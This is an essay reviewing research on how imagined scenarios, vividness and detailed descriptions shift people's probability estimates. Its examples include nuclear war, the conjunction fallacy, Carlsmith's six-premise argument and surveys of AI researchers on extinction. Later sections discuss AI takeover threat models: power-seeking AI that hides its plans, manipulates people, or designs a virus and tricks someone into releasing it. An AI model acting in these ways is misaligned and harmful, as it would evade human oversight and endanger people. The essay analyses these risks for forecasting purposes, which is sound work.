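Repeatedly imagining emotional events made them seem more plausible, especially negative ones. The small rise for neutral events could easily have been due to chance. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in the ease, detail and emotion with which they imagined the events. With only 30 students, these correlations can't show which of the three mattered most, or whether any caused the rise.

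The last column suggests that repetition made the ratings less informative. After imagining the events once, the students rated neutral events as most plausible and negative events as least plausible, as their own expectations implied. After imagining them four times, they rated all three kinds about the same. If those expectations were roughly right, imagining bad events repeatedly made the students lose sight of a real difference in plausibility.

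*Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, a brain-imaging study of 22 people, found a similar increase in average plausibility, from 2.60 to 2.93. But repetition does not change every belief. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) asked 32 young adults to choose everyday events, such as a bike ride, that either fitted their plans for the coming month or clearly did not, and to imagine each event three times. Their images became more detailed, but their belief that the events would happen did not increase. In a second experiment, belief rose for events that people were initially unsure would happen.

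The first experiment could reliably detect only a rise of about half a point or more on a seven-point scale, so it may have missed a smaller one. Still, the difference makes sense, because someone who doesn't own a bicycle has a good reason to doubt that she will go cycling, and picturing the ride doesn't remove that reason. Few people have such a firm basis for judging the chance of a great-power war in 2060. If the result extends from bike rides to wars, imagining an event will most affect the estimates that people are least able to check.

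### Imagination combined with facts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, psychologists at Duke University tested how imagination affects people's judgment of a risk whose size was known. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* presents two of their studies. In one, published in 2021, Alyssa Sinclair, Shabnam Hakimi and colleagues asked some of 735 participants to imagine a scenario involving the virus. All participants then estimated the chance that at least one person in a gathering near their home would be infected, and the researchers told them the actual probability for their area.

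People often badly misjudge the chance that someone in a group is infected. If 1% of a county's residents are infected, the chance of meeting at least one infected person in a random group of 25 is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. Study participants who learned they had underestimated the risk became less willing to do risky things, and the change persisted when they were tested one to three weeks later. Imagining the scenario first made people respond more strongly to the size of their mistake.

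In this study, people learned from the local figures whether to raise or lower their estimates, and imagination made the correction larger. Nobody could give participants an equivalent figure for a world war or an AI catastrophe. In the other study, a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of spreading the virus only among older adults.

### Do vivid messages persuade?

People read about dangers more often than they deliberately imagine them. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the evidence in 1982 and found little support for many campaigners' assumption that a vivid account persuades more people than a dull one. Colourful language, photographs and video usually affected people's judgements no more than plain text did. Stories about individual cases influenced judgements more than statistics did, but such stories differ from statistics in much more than vividness, and the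 similar result for Rokia's story did not replicate.

People may believe that vividness is persuasive partly because they notice it. In 1988, Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues found that participants expected vivid messages to be more persuasive than dull ones, even though the vivid messages had not changed their own opinions any more. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly reported in 1993 that vivid wording made messages less persuasive when people were not paying close attention, apparently because it distracted them from the argument.

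More recent experiments give more support to the idea that vividness persuades. Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola combined the results in a 2016 meta-analysis and found that vivid messages were, on average, somewhat more persuasive. But the experimenters defined vividness in many different ways, so the average covers photographs, gory wording and specific detail. The experiments also measured attitudes and intentions more than probability estimates. A photograph of a burned hand may persuade a reader to support a ban on fireworks without making them think such injuries are more common.

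Some experiments did measure how common people thought something was. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 2010 study in which Karyn Riddle assigned students to watch television programmes that differed in how violent and how vivid they were. Students who had watched the most vivid violence gave higher estimates of crime and police immorality, even though the programmes were fiction and had taught them nothing about real crime rates.

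Mental images may affect feelings more reliably than beliefs. *Mental Imagery*, a review of research on its mechanisms and clinical uses, cites experiments in which participants who pictured an unpleasant scene became more anxious than those who thought about it in words. Many psychiatric patients also report that their mental images feel real even though they know the images aren't. A person can therefore feel as if something is happening without believing that it is, the reverse of the gap Fiske found.

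### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film in which Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors in nearby Lawrence slowly sicken from radiation. About 100 million people watched it. The film was concrete and vivid, and its audience was much like the one Fiske described, which already thought nuclear war quite likely.

William Adams and colleagues ran national telephone surveys immediately before and after the broadcast. They found little change in opinions about defence policy and arms control, or in how likely people thought nuclear war was. This surprised many commentators, who had expected the film to turn the public against President Reagan's nuclear policy.

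A survey of this kind could have missed a modest effect. If half the population watched the film and it persuaded one viewer in ten to change sides on some question, national opinion would move by only five percentage points. With 500 people in each survey, chance can produce a difference of about six points. The network had also publicised the film for weeks, so some people may have changed their minds before the first survey.

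Researchers who followed viewers of *The Day After* more closely found clearer effects on thoughts and feelings. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak reported that the film left people thinking more about nuclear war and more pessimistic about what it would be like. But ABC followed the film with a live debate whose guests included Henry Kissinger and Carl Sagan, so studies of the broadcast can't always separate the film's effect from the debate's.

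It is not obvious that the film should have changed anyone's estimate of how likely nuclear war was. It showed what a war would do to Kansas but gave viewers almost no evidence about whether one would begin. Someone who had expected most people to survive could reasonably have come away wanting more effort to prevent a war without thinking it more likely.

The film's viewers also disagreed about which policy would prevent a war. Reagan watched it a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and make sure that a nuclear war never happened. Supporters of a nuclear freeze watched the same film and concluded that the country should stop building more weapons.

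### Stories about the reader's own life

*The Day After* showed every viewer the same Kansas families. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead used AI to help people write stories about how a danger would affect their own lives. Participants answered questions about their circumstances, and the system used the answers to write the opening of a story, which each participant continued for six or seven minutes. Whenever participants paused, the system suggested a few more words, which they could ignore. They accepted about 17 per cent of these suggestions. The accepted suggestions mostly added physical detail and moved the plot along, while participants wrote more about what they thought and felt.

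The researchers ran two experiments, neither about AI risk. The first, on science funding, had 1,007 American participants. One group used the system to write about facing a 14-month wait for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second experiment had 894 participants, and one group used the system to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. In both experiments, a second group read an expert-written text on the topic, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

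The table gives the advantage of the personal story over each alternative, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness | Expert text | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness | Unrelated story | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support | Expert text | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support | Unrelated story | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

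An advantage of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen writer of a personal story would feel closer to the issue than a randomly chosen reader of the expert text about 60% of the time. The effect on closeness was almost the same for both topics, but support for satellite security rose much more than support for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert text, but it made almost no difference among the rest.

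The closeness results are less surprising given the study's design. One question was how clearly participants could imagine cuts in science funding affecting them personally, and those in the main group had just spent six minutes imagining that. The expert text on science funding also told a very different story, about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, so its readers saw a benefit of research rather than the harm from cutting it that the writers had imagined. Some of the difference may therefore come from the plot rather than from making the story personal.

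Ashkinaze and colleagues did not ask participants how likely the cuts or the cyberattack were, so we can't tell whether the stories changed anyone's probability estimate or made it more accurate. The researchers supplied the 14-month wait, and participants disagreed about it. Some said it helped them picture the problem, while others found it too long to believe. In the satellite experiment, one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

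Some people in the first experiment concentrated on their own predicament and overlooked the wider policy question of science funding, and they made about 13% of the substantive complaints. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the system to make an invented risk feel personal, since the method doesn't require the risk to be real. They measured everything immediately after the writing, so nobody knows how long the effects last.

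### Messages about AI

Some direct evidence exists on how people respond to warnings about AI, although little of it concerns concrete stories. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after the event, in which respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

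Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer twice, but 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%.

These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they were already far more worried than most. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The Harvard surveys had no comparison group. They were anonymous, but some people may still have given higher answers out of politeness to Soares, who was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

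People who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while among the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and nobody raised them. People with different levels of knowledge had given similar estimates before the talk, but afterwards those less familiar with the subject tended to give higher ones. This could mean that people responded sensibly to new information, since a newcomer has more to learn from an hour of argument than an expert does, or that newcomers were simply easier to persuade.

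Kestin and Soares tested a set of arguments, so the rise does not show what a concrete story would do. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, though for everyday harms. They based 24 scenarios about an invented chatbot, Waso, on publicly reported incidents and a list of known types of failure. Each scenario paired an ordinary use of the chatbot with a description of something going wrong. In one, a person cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for recipes without nuts.

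The 960 American participants named a wide range of risks across these situations, whereas earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a few. They readily recognised failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of those that begin earlier, such as problems in how a company collects its data. The concrete settings may have helped people think of more risks, but every participant was given a scenario, so there was no group with an abstract description for comparison. Naming more risks also doesn't mean that people judge correctly how likely each one is.

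Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that AI campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about harms close to home. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, and messages about existential risk the least. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate an AI takeover to their own lives.

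The message test is better evidence than these explanations. The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that thinking about death makes people defend their existing beliefs. About twenty laboratories repeated a classic experiment on the theory for the Many Labs 4 project and did not find the effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also count *The Day After* among the films that mobilised the public, which is a stronger claim than the national surveys support.

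They want people to demand regulation, and they say openly that this is a different goal from improving people's estimates. They recommend stories of present-day harms, such as the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". They acknowledge that such a story can lead people to think these deaths are more common than they are. If extinction is the more serious danger, this strategy might produce useful laws but leave the public with a distorted view of the risks.

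Critics of warnings about extinction from AI say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

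This fits the finding by Trippenbach and colleagues that extinction was the weakest theme, but it removes one reason for avoiding the subject. It also shows that very little text can change what people say about AI. A headline contains almost no evidence about the future and no concrete account of how a catastrophe would happen, so it is hard to count greater concern after reading one as a correction. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also very different from following months of news, where stories compete for space and attention.

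Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment on the effect of reading a full AI scenario. The obvious scenario to test is *AI 2027*, a detailed account by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues of how AI might develop over a few years, which attracted wide attention in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that it feels unrealistic to most readers because they have no intuition for the exponential growth it describes, but they did not test this. Reactions from people who chose to read it can't establish how reading it affects people, because those who chose it were probably already interested in AI.

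A useful experiment would have some participants read *AI 2027* and others read the same arguments in general terms, since the scenario contains a good deal of evidence as well as a story. Researchers would ask separately how likely a catastrophe is, how close it feels and what people are willing to do, and ask again some months later. The experiment should also include an equally detailed scenario in which AI turns out well. If readers of each story came to think its ending more likely, the result would match Carroll's finding that students who imagined Carter or Ford winning the election thought that candidate more likely to win.

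## Should a more detailed description raise or lower a probability estimate?

People who imagine an event in detail tend to think it more likely, but each detail added to a prediction makes it less likely to come true. However, a longer description of how a war might begin can also remind someone of possibilities she had overlooked, which gives her good reason to raise her estimate. Psychologists have studied both effects, and both matter in arguments about the risk from AI.

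### The arithmetic of a story

The conjunction rule states that the probability of two things both happening can't exceed the probability of either one alone. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

The last term is never more than 1, so adding B to a prediction of A can't make it more likely.

Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened. The chance that every step so far has happened falls from 80% after the first step to 64%, 51%, 41%, 33% and finally 26%. A reader could find each step convincing and still be wrong to expect the whole scenario.

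Some details lower a story's probability much more than others. If China closed the Taiwan Strait to foreign warships, the United States would very probably send ships of its own, so adding that response hardly lowers the story's probability, whereas adding that the missiles will land on 2 April lowers it greatly.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often break the rule that adding a detail can't make a statement more likely. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination as a student. Most rated her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When the researchers left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made this mistake. Participants seemed to judge how well each statement fitted the description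 instead of how likely it was.

Adding a cause to a description can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the question gave the age of a different man, only 29% of another group made the error. Age helps to explain a heart attack, which apparently made the combination more convincing.

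In July 1982 the two psychologists tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The table gives the average estimates for this and two similar questions. (Students, not forecasters, answered the one about the flood.)

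| Event in 1983 | Cause added | Event alone | Event and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood drowning over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The forecasters rated the invasion and the break together as more than three times as likely as the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred. An invasion would very probably have led to a break, and that high probability may have raised the forecasters' estimate for the two events together.

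But each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no one contradicted himself. The results also don't show which group was further from the truth. If 0.47% was a fair estimate for an invasion followed by a break, then a break from any cause was at least as likely, and the other group's estimate of 0.14% was too low. Those forecasters may not have thought of Poland, where the communist government had declared martial law seven months earlier.

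Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* examines Gigerenzer's claim that the conjunction fallacy disappears when people think in frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that frequencies help. When they asked students for percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only about 25% made that mistake. A forecaster can similarly imagine 1,000 possible versions of the 2030s and estimate how many include China boarding a tanker, and in how many of those a war follows.

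### Why a list can seem more likely than its heading

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. A description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which Tversky and Koehler called its support. People compare this with the support for the alternative:

judged probability = support for the event ÷ (support for the event + support for the alternative).

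Suppose someone is asked how likely great powers are to go to war before 2050. "War" brings to mind 10 units of support and "no war" brings 90, so she answers 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. If the question instead asks about "a war over Taiwan, the Baltic states, Korea or anything else", it means the same thing, but each item brings its own support to mind, say 8, 5, 3 and 4 units. Support for war now totals 20, so her answer rises to 20 ÷ 110, or 18%.

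Psychologists call this unpacking. She has learned nothing new about the world, though she may have remembered something. If she also unpacked "no war" into the ways a crisis could end peacefully, and this doubled its support to 180, her estimate would return to 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. Unpacking only one side therefore raises that side's estimated probability.

Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen American's death. On average, the students gave natural causes a probability of 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. More than nine in ten American deaths are natural, so the separate questions brought the total closer to the truth. But asking separately also raised the total for accidents, murder and other unnatural causes, which was already much too high. As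 in Lermer and colleagues' word task, estimates rose whether or not they had been too low.

People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. With a full diagram, people gave "all other problems" about 8%. Another group saw the diagram with several of the main causes removed. To cover the missing causes, they should have given "all other problems" about 47%, but they gave it only 14%. Someone who thinks about war only under the heading "anything else" may make a similar mistake.

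Naming a cause can affect what people will pay as well as the probabilities they state. In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on an imagined flight to London. The average offer was $14.12 for a policy covering death from terrorism, $10.31 for mechanical failure and $12.03 for any reason. The last policy covers both of the other causes, so it is worth at least as much as those two policies together, but the average offers for those two add up to $24.43.

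Paying $12.03 for this policy breaks even only if the chance of dying on the flight is about 1 in 8,300. The real chance was more like one in several million, which makes the policy worth a few cents. People therefore offered far too much for all three policies, and naming terrorism made the error slightly worse. Naming terrorism may not have changed their probability estimates, though, since people might pay more to insure against it because they dread it more.

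Unpacking can also lower an estimate. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues compared people's estimates for a general category, such as death from disease, with estimates for lists that covered the same cases. Naming typical examples, such as heart disease and cancer, made little or no difference. Naming atypical ones, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, lowered the estimates, even though the list ended with "or any other disease". Sloman and colleagues thought that people understand "disease" through its typical examples, and that the atypical ones distracted them from those.

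Sloman's participants gave a single estimate for the whole list, while Tversky and Koehler's students judged each cause separately and the researchers added up the answers. Estimating items separately gives people more chances to overestimate. The choice of examples also affects how likely something seems. Someone who warns that AI could destroy humanity with "nano-bots, mind control or some other method" might make the danger seem less likely than if she had given no examples.

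### One route or many

A single detailed story is less likely than the general event, but a list of routes to that event can show that it is more likely than someone had thought, because each route adds to the total chance. Suppose six independent safeguards protect a chemical plant, and each has an 80% chance of holding. The chance that all six hold is 26%, the same as the chance that a story with six independent steps comes true when each step is 80% likely. If a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, the chance of a disaster is 74%, even though each safeguard is unlikely to fail.

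Tversky and Kahneman warned that imagining scenarios is a poor way to judge how likely a plan is to fail. A story in which a careful plan succeeds is easy to make convincing, because each step is likely. Failure can happen in many ways, each unlikely, so no single story of failure seems convincing.

A story can still give someone a reason to raise her estimate if it describes a route to catastrophe that she had overlooked. Suppose she gives war a 10% chance, and four of those percentage points already come from a possible war over Taiwan. A story about a tanker in the Taiwan Strait should not change her estimate unless it contains evidence that such a war is more likely than she thought. But if she had never considered Taiwan, and the story leads her to give that route a 4% chance, her total should rise to nearly 14%.

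Long lists of scenarios can inflate an estimate because few people will give anything a chance of less than 1%. If someone lists 30 routes to a catastrophe and gives each a 1% chance, the total is about 30%, but if the true chance of each is 1 in 10,000, the total should be 0.3%. Philip Tetlock found that experts who worked through many scenarios gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The remedy is to also list the ways the catastrophe could fail to happen, and to make all the probabilities add up to 100%.

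### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to break down the risk from AI in this way is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). To estimate how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity by 2070, he split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
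| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what power would gain them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
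| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises. (His 2023 essay asks, among other things, whether he could have seen such a change coming.)

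He called the original estimate highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also felt that the argument described "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

Critics object that this method produces low numbers almost automatically. Yudkowsky named the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. With a 50% chance of surviving each stage, Trump's overall chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination.

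A single surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. A better reason to doubt it is that a candidate who has survived three stages must be stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be higher. If the six probabilities are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the combined probability is 14%, seven times Silver's figure.

Carlsmith discusses this mistake and two others. People may not fully imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that every extra premise lowers the total. They may also overlook ways the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive.

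Small errors of this kind would greatly change the overall estimate. Carlsmith's would have been 12% if he had given each of the first five premises ten percentage points more, and under 2% if he had given each ten points less.

He replies that using fewer premises is also risky, because some events require many things to go wrong together, and a forecaster who doesn't multiply the probabilities of the steps may not notice. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as an argument that humanity will avoid the catastrophe, which gave about 95%.

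The agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith deliberately made them consistent and said he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A fairer test would give the short version to people who had never seen the long one.

People can still reach a high estimate using the six-premise format. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own figures, and their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. The reviewers with the highest estimates thought most of the premises were very likely.

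Carlsmith treats his 5% as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI because the premises do not cover every route. He would have added perhaps one or two percentage points for the routes they omit.

### When every route looks unlikely

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. In the argument that followed, sceptics asked exactly how this would happen. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* describes one suggested route, in which an AI system designs a deadly virus and tricks someone into making and releasing it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objected that making such a virus takes many steps and that the effort fails if any of them goes wrong.

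Xing applied the conjunction rule to a single route, but Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, emphasised that there are many. He mentioned viruses, cyberattacks and manipulating people by talking to them, and added that there were "countless other ways", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that power-seeking AI, once it had caused a trillion dollars of damage, would take power from nearly everyone. If this could happen in five independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 41%. So a sceptic could be right that each of the five is unlikely even if Carlsmith's estimate is also right.

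But the routes are probably not independent. All of them require an AI system that seeks power and can hide its plans, and most require control of laboratories, factories or weapons. Reliably preventing any one of these would block many routes at once. Carlsmith's earlier premises are shared requirements like these, which is why he multiplies them. The number of routes matters only once those requirements are met, and even then a long list adds little to the overall probability if each route has almost no chance of succeeding.

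### How wording changes researchers' answers

Surveys of AI researchers also show that the description of an event affects its estimated probability. In the largest series of these surveys, run by the research group AI Impacts, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too. The estimated date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

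The researchers gave dates decades later for occupations. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2023 figures from Grace (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the results.

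| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts is not sure why the gap is so large, but unpacking may be part of the reason. Before researchers answered the question about all occupations, they estimated dates for particular ones, such as surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case will probably give a later date. Researchers asked about "every task" have no hard case in mind unless they look for one.

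The question about extinction also had several wordings in the surveys, and different researchers saw different ones. Each researcher typed in a percentage. The table gives the answers from 2023.

| What AI might cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
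| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a time limit lowered the mean slightly, as it should. But researchers gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction caused by AI in any way, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The invasion of Poland example showed the same pattern. Mentioning loss of control either made the story more convincing or reminded researchers of a danger that the general question had not brought to mind.

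The difference between medians of 5% and 10% looks larger than it is, because most people answer in round numbers. Grace reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. The median reaches 10% when half of them give at least that, so a small change in the answers can double it. This probably explains part of why the median for the general question rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and the latest survey, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

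Estimates vary far more between researchers than between wordings of the question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Portfolio reports that about 10% of invited researchers took part, and that those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

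News reports often change the question again. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The researchers had estimated a 5% chance of either extinction or a permanent loss of human power, and by the logic of the conjunction rule, their estimate for extinction alone shouldn't be higher.

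Individual predictions are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but set no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with Williams but saw a 50% chance of regulation that would remove the danger would put the overall risk at 35%.

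The answer options can also affect estimates. At a Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares asked the audience almost the same general question as AI Impacts, but offered seven ranges instead of a blank to fill in. Only one range was below 5%, the median estimate among researchers in 2023, and the middle range was 40 to 60%. People who are unsure often choose the middle option, and the median answer before the talk fell in that range. But the audience had chosen to come to a talk about extinction, so the ranges were probably not the main reason for its high estimates.

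The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP* after a reader objected. The expected share of the panel can be very different from the probability. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, the average answer would be 23%, even though they all expected most of the panel to reject "rapid".

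The institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed the public about human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of very unlikely events with their odds, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

People answering in percentages may see 1% as the smallest sensible answer, while a list of very rare events suggests that a tiny number is expected. Because the second group had both the examples and the new format, the comparison can't separate their effects. It does suggest that many people have no settled estimate of the chance of extinction. The median American in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues also gave extinction a 5% chance this century, but might have given a very different figure if asked for odds.

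## Do scenario exercises make forecasts more accurate?

Most people who answer a survey about extinction give each question a minute or two, but governments and companies also pay for exercises in which experts spend hours or days working through possible futures. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes a large industry offering services including scenario planning, tabletop exercises and red teams. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought scenarios could give planners "ersatz experience" of situations with no clear precedent (Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020). If he was right, working through scenarios should improve people's forecasts, but few researchers have tested this. The two most informative tests, both by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, seem to contradict each other.

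### Tetlock's experts and the future of Canada

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003 they had made 82,361 forecasts (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret the world through one favourite theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty. Foxes were usually more accurate. They also changed their minds more readily when events surprised them. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that foxes moved their beliefs 59 per cent as far as probability theory required, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs.

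Scenario consultants promise to make their clients more open-minded, so Tetlock tried their technique on some of his experts. One exercise, held while Quebec's separatists were pressing for a referendum, was about whether Canada would break up. Another was about Japan's economy. In the Canadian exercise, the experts first answered the simple question of whether the country would break up. They then gave a probability to each branch in a set of possible futures, which combined the separatist party's election results, the outcome of a referendum, economic downturns and the level of bitterness between the two sides.

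The branches covered the same possibilities as the simple question, so both sets of probabilities should have added up to 100%. Those for the simple question did, but those for the branches averaged 158% in total, and Collins gives the foxes' total as 209%. If half the experts were foxes, the hedgehogs must have averaged about 107%, so nearly all of the excess came from the normally better forecasters. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), adds that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. Hedgehogs avoided the mistake because they dismissed the stranger possibilities.

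Support theory predicts this pattern when people judge the items on a list one at a time. Tetlock described how an expert might picture Quebec leaving Canada, the Maritime provinces trying to keep their ties to Ontario, and Alberta considering closer ties to the United States. With such vivid and plausible stories in mind, he wrote, it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

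Scenario exercises often end with a step like dividing each probability by the total, which makes the probabilities add up to 100% but does not restore the accuracy lost during the exercise. Suppose a fox starts by giving Canada an 80% chance of holding together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After working through the branches, she gives a total of 90% to those in which Canada holds together and 70% to those in which it breaks up. Dividing both by 1.6 produces 56% and 44%, so her estimate of a break-up has more than doubled. If Canada then holds together, her Brier score worsens from 0.08 to 0.39.

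Tetlock's foxes also did not return to their original answers after the correction, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Caplan notes that the exercise led people to assign higher probabilities to events that did not happen.

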